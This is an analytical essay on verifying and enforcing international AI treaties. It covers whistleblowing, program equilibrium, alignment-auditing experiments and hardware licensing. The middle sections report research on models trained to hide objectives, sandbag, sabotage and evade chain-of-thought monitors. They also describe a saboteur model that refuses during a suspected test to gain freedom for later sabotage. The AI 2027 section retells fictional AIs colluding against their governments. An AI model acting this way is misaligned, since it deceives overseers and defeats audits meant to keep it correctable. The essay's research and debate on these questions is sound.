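Later proposals for AI treaties also rely on information from people, but they can work without a lie detector. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff in less than a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit.

Interviews can reveal a lie without a polygraph, because people who make up a story together have to agree on the details. Baker and colleagues suggested asking employees about facts that should match their employer's declaration, or letting them read the parts about their own work. An engineer might know nothing about a treaty violation and still notice that the declaration describes her project incorrectly. Inspectors would see only her answer, and their questions would come from a narrow list so that she did not reveal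 other secrets.

It is harder to let someone report a violation without her government noticing. Encrypted messages are little use to an employee who works under a camera. Baker and colleagues proposed that employers regularly send staff on short visits to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so informers would not stand out. Scher suggested that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. But an official in the room would silence most informers, so the same arrangement can't both protect a government from intrusive questions and get inspectors honest answers.

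Money might encourage people to come forward, although Scher and colleagues warned that governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray them. Baker and colleagues would pay only for reports that inspectors could confirm, to discourage false ones. People working on a forbidden AI project may also come forward because they fear the result. Scher wanted world leaders to declare publicly that taking part in such a project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. The model for this declaration is a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role.

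Scher and Baker's group disagree about whether to develop lie detection. Scher would sponsor research into it and use it as an extra check on researchers and on officials who might know of secret projects. Baker and colleagues recommended against developing it because they were worried about abuse. If a machine could reveal whether a minister planned to break a treaty, officials could also use it to find out whether citizens planned to vote against them. Interviews and whistleblowing reveal less, but they are less dangerous if governments use them for other purposes.

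### Can a whole conspiracy forget?

Memory erasure protects the leader but not the people who carry out her order. At least some of the engineers building a secret data centre have to remember it from one day to the next, and inspectors can interview them too. The plot therefore depends on keeping its members off the list of "key officials". Baker and colleagues suggested checking who really does the work, for example by looking at scientific publications and testing whether people know what their jobs require.

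Forgetting also creates a problem for the plotters. The leader now sincerely wants to keep the treaty, and the protocol obliges her to search for violations. She can demand budgets, visit laboratories and dismiss anyone who obstructs her. Her subordinates have to hide the project from her, and she no longer remembers asking them to. If she finds it, she may well report it.

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. They counted 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. If each person who knew about a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people would report it within a year would be about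 94%. With 85 people it would be about 57%, and with ten it would be less than 10%.

A government would try to lower all these numbers by choosing loyal people, watching them closely and telling each of them as little as possible. If the chance of a report fell to 0.1% per person, a project with 287 people would have a 75% chance of lasting a year undetected. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers after joining the treaty that banned such weapons in 1975. Western governments learned how large it was only when a senior scientist in the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Most of the workers presumably knew little, and those who knew more had good reason to be afraid.

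Baker and colleagues expected some people to remain as leaders, supervisors and data centre staff even if research were automated. But a few dozen carefully chosen people are much easier to control than a few hundred.

After Bostrom's transition, the subordinates may be digital minds. A government could then save its staff as they were before a forbidden project began, have copies do the work, and let inspectors interview only the originals. The originals would know nothing about the project, so even a perfect lie detector would not expose it. The inspectors would have to find the copies, so they would again face the problem of finding hidden computers.

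## Can the goals of an AI system be inspected?

If AI systems design a state's weapons or advise its ministers, inspectors will want to know what those systems are trying to achieve. Bostrom suggested that auditing firms might certify an agent by studying its track record, testing it in simulated environments or reading its source code (p. 176). He also suggested that the parties to a treaty might jointly oversee the design of its enforcer, so that all of them could trust it (p. 182).

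Bostrom made the first remark while asking whether music, humour and play would survive among digital minds because they advertise qualities that others cannot observe directly, as a peacock's tail does. He was sceptical, partly because an audit could give the same information and require much less from an honest agent. Applying this idea to treaties extends his argument to a harder case. A state that fools an auditor may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is worth far more than the loan a borrower could get the same way, so the state will put far more resources into the deception.

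Experiments so far suggest that auditors can find a goal that an AI system does not try to hide, but they cannot yet reliably find one that its developers have trained it to hide.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an ideal form of source-code inspection using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both defect and each gets 1. Two states that cannot check each other's compliance with a treaty are in a similar position.

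Suppose each player submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

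If both players submit CliqueBot, the codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, and one who switches to a program that always cooperates gets 0, because CliqueBot defects against any code that differs from its own. Neither player can gain by switching, so rivals who care only about their own payoffs can cooperate in a single round. Submitting the code works as a precommitment, since neither player can change it after the other has read it. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

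CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, would make it defect. Two governments that wrote the same policy in different programming languages would therefore get 1 each instead of 2. They could give each program a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody would have to approve every version in advance.

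A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoided this with mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate instead of getting stuck, as a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows. Löb proved that if a formal system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Suppose the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof. Each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can establish this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates.

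FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and no opponent can exploit one as long as its logic is sound. But a FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would receive 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. A rival that reasoned like PrudentBot would exploit a state that promised to keep a treaty unconditionally.

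These results apply only to programs simple enough for someone to prove what they will do. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that their agents are often far from efficient, since a practical FairBot has to search every proof up to some length. The theory also leaves out the secrets a government would expose by opening its AI system to a rival.

### Looking for a planted goal

The code that runs a language model consists mostly of instructions for multiplying numbers. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody writes by hand. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in two of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights, and none is labelled as a goal. Auditors therefore question the model, search its training data and measure the activity inside it.

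Researchers can check these methods by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) called this an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its grading, and then to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing what had been planted, and three found it.

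Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described the same game with AI auditors. A single auditor succeeded in 13% of attempts and often stuck to its first idea. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the auditors. Tools for searching the training data and interpreting the model's internal activity were key to winning, and a government would be reluctant to give a rival access to its training data or its model's internals.

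In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess when questioned. An AI auditor then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

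The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest group, it succeeded about 51% of the time, averaged across the tools. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing, it succeeded only 22% of the time. No tool raised that rate by more than about two percentage points. A 22% rate is well below even the 50% detection rate that an ordinary treaty needed in the earlier payoff example. The study's auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues also warned that planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise gradually during training.

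Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. A researcher using an automated auditing tool identified all five within two hours. The tool's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but they were lost among notes on thousands of other conversations, and the researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treaty inspectors might need many people to do this reading, and a cheating government would have a strong incentive to train its models to hide.

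### A lie detector for machines

Researchers can measure an AI model's internal activity directly. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a score. Researchers fit the formula to examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers, then use it to score new ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tried such probes on models that hid their abilities during tests, which is known as sandbagging. A country could use sandbagging to pass off a powerful model as one below a treaty's limit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the experiment. One team prepared five models, and another team had to say which were sandbagging. Two were, and the other three were honest models with odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

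After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. They then got another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models, but they still classified only two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

The probes did better than conversation or reading transcripts. They detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms about honest models with strange habits, and the auditors found it hard to know which readings to trust. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tried adjusting the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

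Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging easier to undo than to detect. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance in every case. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. But inspectors enforcing a limit on capabilities may not need to prove intent. They could train every model this way, if its owner allowed it, and judge it by its best result. The method may work less well on a model that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own goals, because Taylor and colleagues planted the sandbagging directly. They also tested only a few models against one team of auditors, which is too little evidence to establish a general detection rate.

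### When a model recognises the test

Bostrom's track records and simulations are useful only if an agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment refused an improper request after reasoning that the situation might be a test. It wrote that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three big companies in the study did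 best. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), an earlier study by Needham and colleagues found that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or changes its behaviour as a result. Inspectors also cannot assume that a model's answers will show when it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used probes of six models' internal activity to distinguish test questions from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognised the test. The probes may partly have picked up differences in writing style, since the test questions came from standard benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats.

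Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a clean test record is no longer strong evidence of safety if a model can recognise tests and behave well during them.

Running more tests may help. Suppose a model breaks a treaty whenever it believes it is in real use, and mistakes one test in 100 for real use. If its mistakes are independent, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. But if all the tests share a detail that reveals they are tests, 300 may be no better than one. A cautious model could also wait until it was almost certain it wasn't being tested. It would then have to pass up many real opportunities to cheat, so realistic tests could limit the damage even if they never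 caught it.

Inspectors with access to a model's internal activity could try to weaken the signal that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing this signal also changed safety-relevant behaviour. To allow this kind of inspection, a government would have to let foreign inspectors alter its model, or at least a copy of it.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. This has been one of the easiest ways to see what a model is trying to do, but it may be getting less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely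 to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model's documentation called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also stressed that the findings came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

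That reassurance matters less for a treaty, because a government that wanted its AI to work on a forbidden project would probably instruct or train it to evade inspectors. The tests in which OpenAI did the same are therefore more relevant. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quoted safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning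 readable. A treaty could include such a standard, though each party would give up some efficiency if the new designs work better.

### Models that refuse to break a treaty

States could agree on good goals for their AI systems instead of searching for bad ones. Scher and Thiergart proposed that countries design their AI systems to follow a shared set of principles, including a refusal to violate international agreements. This would matter most if AI systems did much of a country's intellectual work. A government's best researchers might then be AI systems that would refuse to work on a secret weapons project. Such refusals would partly replace the human whistleblowers lost to automation.

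Scher and Thiergart thought inspecting an AI system's goals was probably feasible for the systems of 2024, given a few years of research and considerable effort. They thought it might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, because it would be much like solving the control problem.

A model also has to recognise a violation before it can refuse. A government could divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different copy. Since the government would hold the weights, it could also retrain the model not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues needed only one example to undo planted sandbagging, which suggests that retraining might take little effort, though a well-designed refusal could be harder to remove.

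Each side would want to test the other's models for the agreed principles without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides might do the testing and report only the result. But the two sides would first have to establish that the AI inspector had no hidden loyalties, which again requires inspecting an AI system's goals.

### Is the inspected model the one in use?

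Even a perfect audit certifies only the model that the auditors examined. A government could present an honest model for inspection and use a different one in secret. Program equilibrium avoids this difficulty by assuming that the code a player reads is the code that makes the other player's choice.

Scher and Thiergart proposed checking that a model uses the same code and weights in use as in testing. Nvidia's chips already offer protected areas that could be restricted to software both sides had approved, without exposing either side's sensitive data to the other. They expected simple versions of the check to be available soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. The check therefore depends on methods for proving what a chip is running, which are still unfinished.

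Inspectors would have to check a model's instructions as well as match its weights, because instructions can change what it does. Half the models in AuditBench learned their hidden behaviour from documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and the researchers brought out that behaviour by telling the models that they were PRISM-4. Auditors who tested the same weights without that instruction might have missed the behaviour. Inspectors would also have to check any later training and repeat the audit after significant changes. A model that kept learning from its work would need almost continuous inspection.

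They would also need to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggested using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for declared models, but a government might secretly train another model on undeclared chips. The enforcer that Bostrom proposed on page 182 would be easier to check, because the parties would build it together and could control the machines it runs on.

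## Who would enforce the treaty, and would the enforcer be a world government?

Few treaties have a police force to enforce them. When one country cheats, the others can complain, impose sanctions or stop complying too. Bostrom thought that detecting violations would sometimes be enough, because the violator would not want the others to withdraw (pp. 181–182). If two countries limit their fishing fleets and one secretly builds extra boats, the other can build more too once it finds out, and both will lose the fish they wanted to save. A government that expects this response has little reason to cheat.

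The threat of withdrawal doesn't deter a government that would gain more from cheating than it could lose. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Sanctions have hurt its economy, but it has kept its nuclear weapons. A power close to a decisive strategic advantage would have even less to fear, because it might soon dominate everyone who could punish it.

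For such cases, Bostrom proposed an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against one or several signatories (p. 182). All the signatories would oversee its design so that each could trust it. Bostrom conceded that if the treaty covered the vital security interests of rival states, the agency would in effect be a singleton. He called it a "global superintelligent Leviathan", after the 1651 book in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace.

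The agency would therefore need the strength of a world government, but it might only stop forbidden weapons projects and leave taxes, schools and courts to the signatories. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton need not have the rigidity of a large bureaucracy or its tendency to expand its own powers. But an agency strong enough to defeat every country could also impose taxes on them. Elections, courts and soldiers who can refuse orders restrain ordinary constitutional governments, whereas Bostrom relied on the design of the agency's goals to restrain it.

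### How strong would the agency have to be?

Bostrom may concede more than he needs to. Suppose two rival powers each have a military strength of 1 and the agency has 1.5. The agency could defeat either power alone, but the two together could defeat the agency, so they could abolish it if they both wanted to. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, which this agency would lack. The agency could enforce the treaty with even less strength if the injured party always fought on its side.

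This balance lasts only while nobody's strength changes much. If one power doubled its strength in a year and the agency stayed the same, the agency could no longer defeat it. The agency would have to keep up with the strongest signatory's technology or stop that signatory from getting stronger. To keep up, it would need access to every power's research. To hold a signatory back, it would have to regulate science and industry far beyond the weapons named in the treaty.

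Speed creates the same pressure. If a decisive breakthrough can come within hours, a council of ministers would not have time to meet and vote, so the agency would have to act without its members' consent. The members could review the decision only after the agency had used force.

If violations take longer, the enforcer can be less powerful. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop AI development well before superintelligence, when a forbidden project might still need months and thousands of chips. Human governments would have time to argue about the evidence. A treaty signed before the transition could therefore rely on weaker institutions than the one Bostrom described, although it would have to prevent the transition from happening in secret.

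### Can distrustful rivals build an enforcer together?

Bostrom's solution depends on highly effective motivation selection, so it assumes that somebody has solved most of the control problem. He expected superintelligent designers to have better odds of success, but those odds might not satisfy a government about to hand over its security. If it thought the design had a 95% chance of working, it would still face a 5% chance of arming an enemy stronger than itself.

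Solving the control problem would also not be enough, because designers could then give a system the goals they want, including a hidden loyalty to one side. Each government would have to check that the other's engineers had not planted such a loyalty, and the auditing experiments described earlier show how hard that can be. Joint oversight also works poorly if one side is much more capable. When one country's AI systems are a few months ahead, the other's experts may not understand what they are approving.

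Rivals can build some things together without trusting each other. For example, suppose two governments want to choose inspection sites at random. Each secretly picks a large random number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal both numbers and combine them with a formula whose result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers was random, so each government has to trust only itself. Nobody knows how to get the same guarantee for an AI system, where a single hidden instruction from one contributor might change how the whole system behaves.

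Alternatively, each side could build its own enforcer, with the two acting only when they agree. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, independently of the other. If either could act alone, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was faulty and might attack an innocent country. If both had to agree, a wrongful attack would require faults in both, which has a 1% chance. But a fault in either could then block action against a real violation, and the chance of at least one fault would still be 19%.

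In practice, each government would want its own enforcer to protect it. The United Nations Security Council already has this problem, because any of its five permanent members can veto action. Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria after investigators found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Bostrom proposed a single agency partly because it could act against a signatory that objected. Stronger safeguards for each party against the agency would also make it easier for a violator to avoid enforcement.

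### The treaty AI in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains a detailed version of Bostrom's idea. In both of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to carry out a treaty between the two countries. According to a note in the darker ending, once developers can make a superintelligence follow a list of principles, they can make it follow a treaty. The note adds that the first step is impossible today, so the scenario makes the same assumption about the control problem as Bostrom's book.

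Consensus-1 differs from Bostrom's agency in how it gets its power. Bostrom wanted an outside force strong enough to defeat a signatory, while in *AI 2027* both countries replace their own AI systems with the enforcer, and each monitors the other to check that the replacement is happening. A government that broke the treaty partway through the replacement would have to fight both its rival and part of its own infrastructure.

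In the scenario's example, a country has replaced 30% of its systems. If fighting strength depended only on the number of AI chips, and the two countries started with equal numbers, a government that broke the treaty at that point would command 70% of its own chips and face the other 30% plus all of its rival's. Its opponents would outnumber it 130 to 70, or almost two to one. If the country had replaced only 5% of its systems, they would outnumber it by just 105 to 95, so the treaty offers little protection at the beginning.

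An unequal start makes this early period more dangerous. A country with twice as many chips as its rival would outnumber its opponents until it had replaced a quarter of its own chips. The treaty could require the stronger country to replace that quarter before the weaker one began. This would be fairly safe for the stronger country, because the weaker one would still face twice its own number of chips if it attacked.

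The method also helps with hidden data centres. Either country could keep some secret chips running forbidden AI, but most of its own infrastructure would have to be used to find and expose them. The treaty could work without inspectors first finding every chip. This improves on Bostrom's proposal, since he did not explain how his agency would find an encrypted weapons programme.

The two endings show what could go wrong even if the mechanism worked. In the darker one, which follows a decision to keep racing, the American and Chinese AI systems both have goals their developers never intended. People think the systems' successor, Consensus-1, has the goal of making both countries flourish. The Americans ceremoniously replace their old chips under international monitoring. But the two systems have compromised with each other, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals instead. In 2030 it kills almost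 everyone with biological weapons.

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the American developers slow down, the American AI system does what its developers want, but the Chinese system secretly has other aims. The Chinese system offers to betray its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems write a public treaty as a decoy and build an enforcer that will also carry out their private deal. The White House knows about the deal, but Beijing does not. The treaty prevents a war, but around 2030 the AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government. China then holds democratic elections, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

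Bostrom relied on the rival parties to check the design for each other's tricks. This works only if each party's designers are loyal to it. In the darker ending, the designers on both sides would rather cooperate with each other than with the people they work for, so having two teams does not protect those people. In the other ending, the Americans warn China that its system is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a ruse and refuse to let American experts examine it. They agree to run tests designed by the American AI on their own computers, but the system wrongly passes, possibly through sabotage. Even a good lie detector might not help, since China would not trust one built by American AI.

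The story shows that a treaty can outlast one of the governments that signed it, but it is not evidence that any of this will happen, and Kokotajlo and colleagues recommended neither ending. China would have needed to trust its own AI before it could safely use that AI to check the Americans.

### An enforcer that might never change

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most extreme claim about how long such an agency could last. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set up such an institution and give it the strength to defend itself.

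Human institutions change because people die, forget and persuade one another. Software can avoid much of this. An institution could store its goals in many digital copies, compare them and repair any that had changed. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage every year, independently of the others, and the institution restores damaged copies to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 0.03%, which is too high for the goals to last a million years. With 21 copies, the chance of this happening at any point in a million years is about three in 100 billion.

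That calculation concerns stored files, which are the easy part. An institution must also apply its goals to situations its founders never imagined, and an attack could damage every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues proposed keeping trustworthy AI systems to interpret the original intentions and checking those systems against earlier versions. Their proposal again assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend. If they cannot, the institution might preserve the wrong goals.

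A permanent enforcer would be more useful to the parties but also more dangerous. A state might disarm more willingly if it knew that the agency would still protect it after its rivals had changed governments many times. But mistakes would last too. If the founders wrote a bad rule about which digital minds deserve protection, the agency might enforce it against everyone who later saw the error. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel defines lock-in using Bostrom's concept of a singleton, so that the values of an AGI singleton are locked in if they do not change over time.

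The parties could include an amendment procedure in the treaty. If every signatory had to agree to a change, no majority could turn the agency against a minority, but one country could stop the others from fixing an obvious mistake. An expiry date would force the parties to review the agency every few years, but as the date approached, each would have a reason to prepare secretly for a world without the agency. Another difficulty, illustrated by the Chinese government in *AI 2027*, is that whoever controls a country after a coup may also inherit its vote.

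### Chips that stop without permission

Some proposals would enforce limits through hardware. A chip could need a digital licence that lasts only a few days, and its owner would have to request a new one before it expires. If inspectors have found a violation, the enforcers can refuse to renew the licence, and the chip will stop working without anyone having to enter the country or fight its soldiers.

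Licences with a time limit would have to be short. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in less than three days. With monthly licences, a country could finish the forbidden training run long before its chips stopped. Licences could instead allow a fixed number of calculations, so that a chip working faster would need a new licence sooner.

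Someone still has to decide who gets a licence. If one government held the digital key that signs licences, it could shut down its rivals' chips. The governments could instead divide the key among, say, five holders and require three of them to sign. No single government could then license a secret project or stop everyone else's work, though any three holders could cut off the other two.

Two rival powers cannot use this compromise by themselves. If one signature is enough for a licence, each power can license its own violations, and if both are required, each can shut down the other's chips. They could give a third key to a neutral body and require any two of the three signatures, but then the neutral body would settle every dispute between them. It would have no army, but in an economy that ran on AI, losing licences might do as much damage as a blockade.

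The method also fails if a country can remove the lock from its chips in a laboratory or make chips without one. A licensing system would therefore be more useful against companies and smaller countries than against a power with its own chip industry. Existing chips would need the lock too, or inspectors would have to find and remove those chips.

### Could states enforce the treaty themselves?

Under today's draft treaties, governments would do most of the enforcing. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require its members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against anyone developing superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses measures against violators, including sanctions and destroying their infrastructure. The draft that Scher and his colleagues wrote would use security guarantees and access to AI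 infrastructure to encourage reluctant countries to join. They expected a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to suppress dangerous development elsewhere.

Such a coalition could act against most countries but might struggle to restrain its leading members. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the main threat of retaliation would come from the other, so enforcement between them would be a form of deterrence.

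Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based their plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on deterrence. They expected that if one great power used AI to seek dominance, its rivals would spy on the project and sabotage it if necessary, first with cyberattacks and in the worst case with missiles. Since every power could do this to the others, none could expect its own attempt to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommended that states keep it stable by setting out in advance how they would escalate and by leaving AI projects open to disruption.

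Deterrence avoids the need to build a trustworthy central enforcer, but each state must judge for itself whether a rival's project is a threat. If American spies mistake a Chinese medical project for a bid for dominance and the United States sabotages it, China may regard the sabotage as an act of war. A treaty with inspections could reduce such mistakes. Deterrence may also weaken after the transition, because digital minds can keep backups, and a rival would have to find enough of the copies before the project finished.

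States could agree on something less violent than missiles, such as an off-switch for dangerous projects that several of them share. Who can use it matters as much as it does for licences. If ten governments could each use the switch alone, and each had a 2% chance in any year of using it by mistake or for blackmail, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 18% a year. Requiring several governments to agree would lower that figure, but a violator would then need fewer allies to block the switch.

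A multi-sovereign arrangement would combine a central body with deterrence. An international organisation would run most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure data centres and could cut off a member that broke the rules. The members would keep their own ways of halting work in those data centres, so they could stop the organisation if it became tyrannical. In an extreme case, one state could act alone. This safeguard addresses a weakness in Bostrom's proposal, but it works only if the organisation's most important machines stay vulnerable. The arrangement also does little about chips hidden outside the system.

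In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published its own recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the plan in a video, describe a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. People would then spend a cautious decade solving the control problem, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Because governments could reverse the process, the plan is quite different from Bostrom's agency, which no single signatory could overrule.

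Supporters call the plan "trustless", which *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* takes to mean that neither side can defect even if it wants to. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this is an overstatement, because rivals would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. The plan would cover about 99% of the world's computing power after roughly three years, but Friedman notes that the project's own assessment rates much of the essential work as not started or not on track.

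Friedman is right that Plan A reduces the need for trust without removing it. His objection applies even more strongly to Bostrom's agency, since the parties would have to trust everything on Friedman's list and an armed AI as well. But Bostrom's agency could overpower a violator, whereas Plan A rests on a deal between two governments, neither of which could easily force the other to comply.

Deterrence also works less well for enforcing promises to share benefits than for enforcing limits on weapons. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing benefit-sharing over time among the likely difficulties for agreements on advanced AI. A small country that gives up its AI industry in return for a share of the profits may have no way, ten years later, to punish a leading power that stops paying. Bostrom's agency could protect such a country, which is one reason weaker states might prefer a strong enforcer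 to a balance of power.

### The danger of tyranny

Bostrom worries that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it and that it might last forever. These worries also apply to his treaty enforcer. Its designers would make it hard to overthrow, because an agency that a violator could overthrow would be useless. In the pages on treaties, Bostrom mentions that the agency would raise many of the same issues as a singleton formed earlier (p. 182), but he does not discuss what people could do if its design turned out to be wrong.

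In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a collection that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian governments fell partly because their leaders died and less committed successors replaced them, and partly because their people and officials could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer country beside it, and better surveillance, loyalty tests and longer lives for leaders might remove the other weaknesses. An AI enforcer of the kind Finnveden and colleagues described would have no succession problem.

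Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but they show how much protection he thought having many independent countries provides.

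A treaty enforcer would remove only some of that protection. The signatories would still be separate countries, so people could compare them and perhaps emigrate, and a badly governed country could copy a better one. Caplan's figure of 25% therefore doesn't apply directly to an agency that only controls weapons. But an agency that prevented all wars would also protect dictators from foreign armies. Under such a treaty, for example, nobody could have invaded Nazi Germany. No country could provide an outside check on the agency itself, either.

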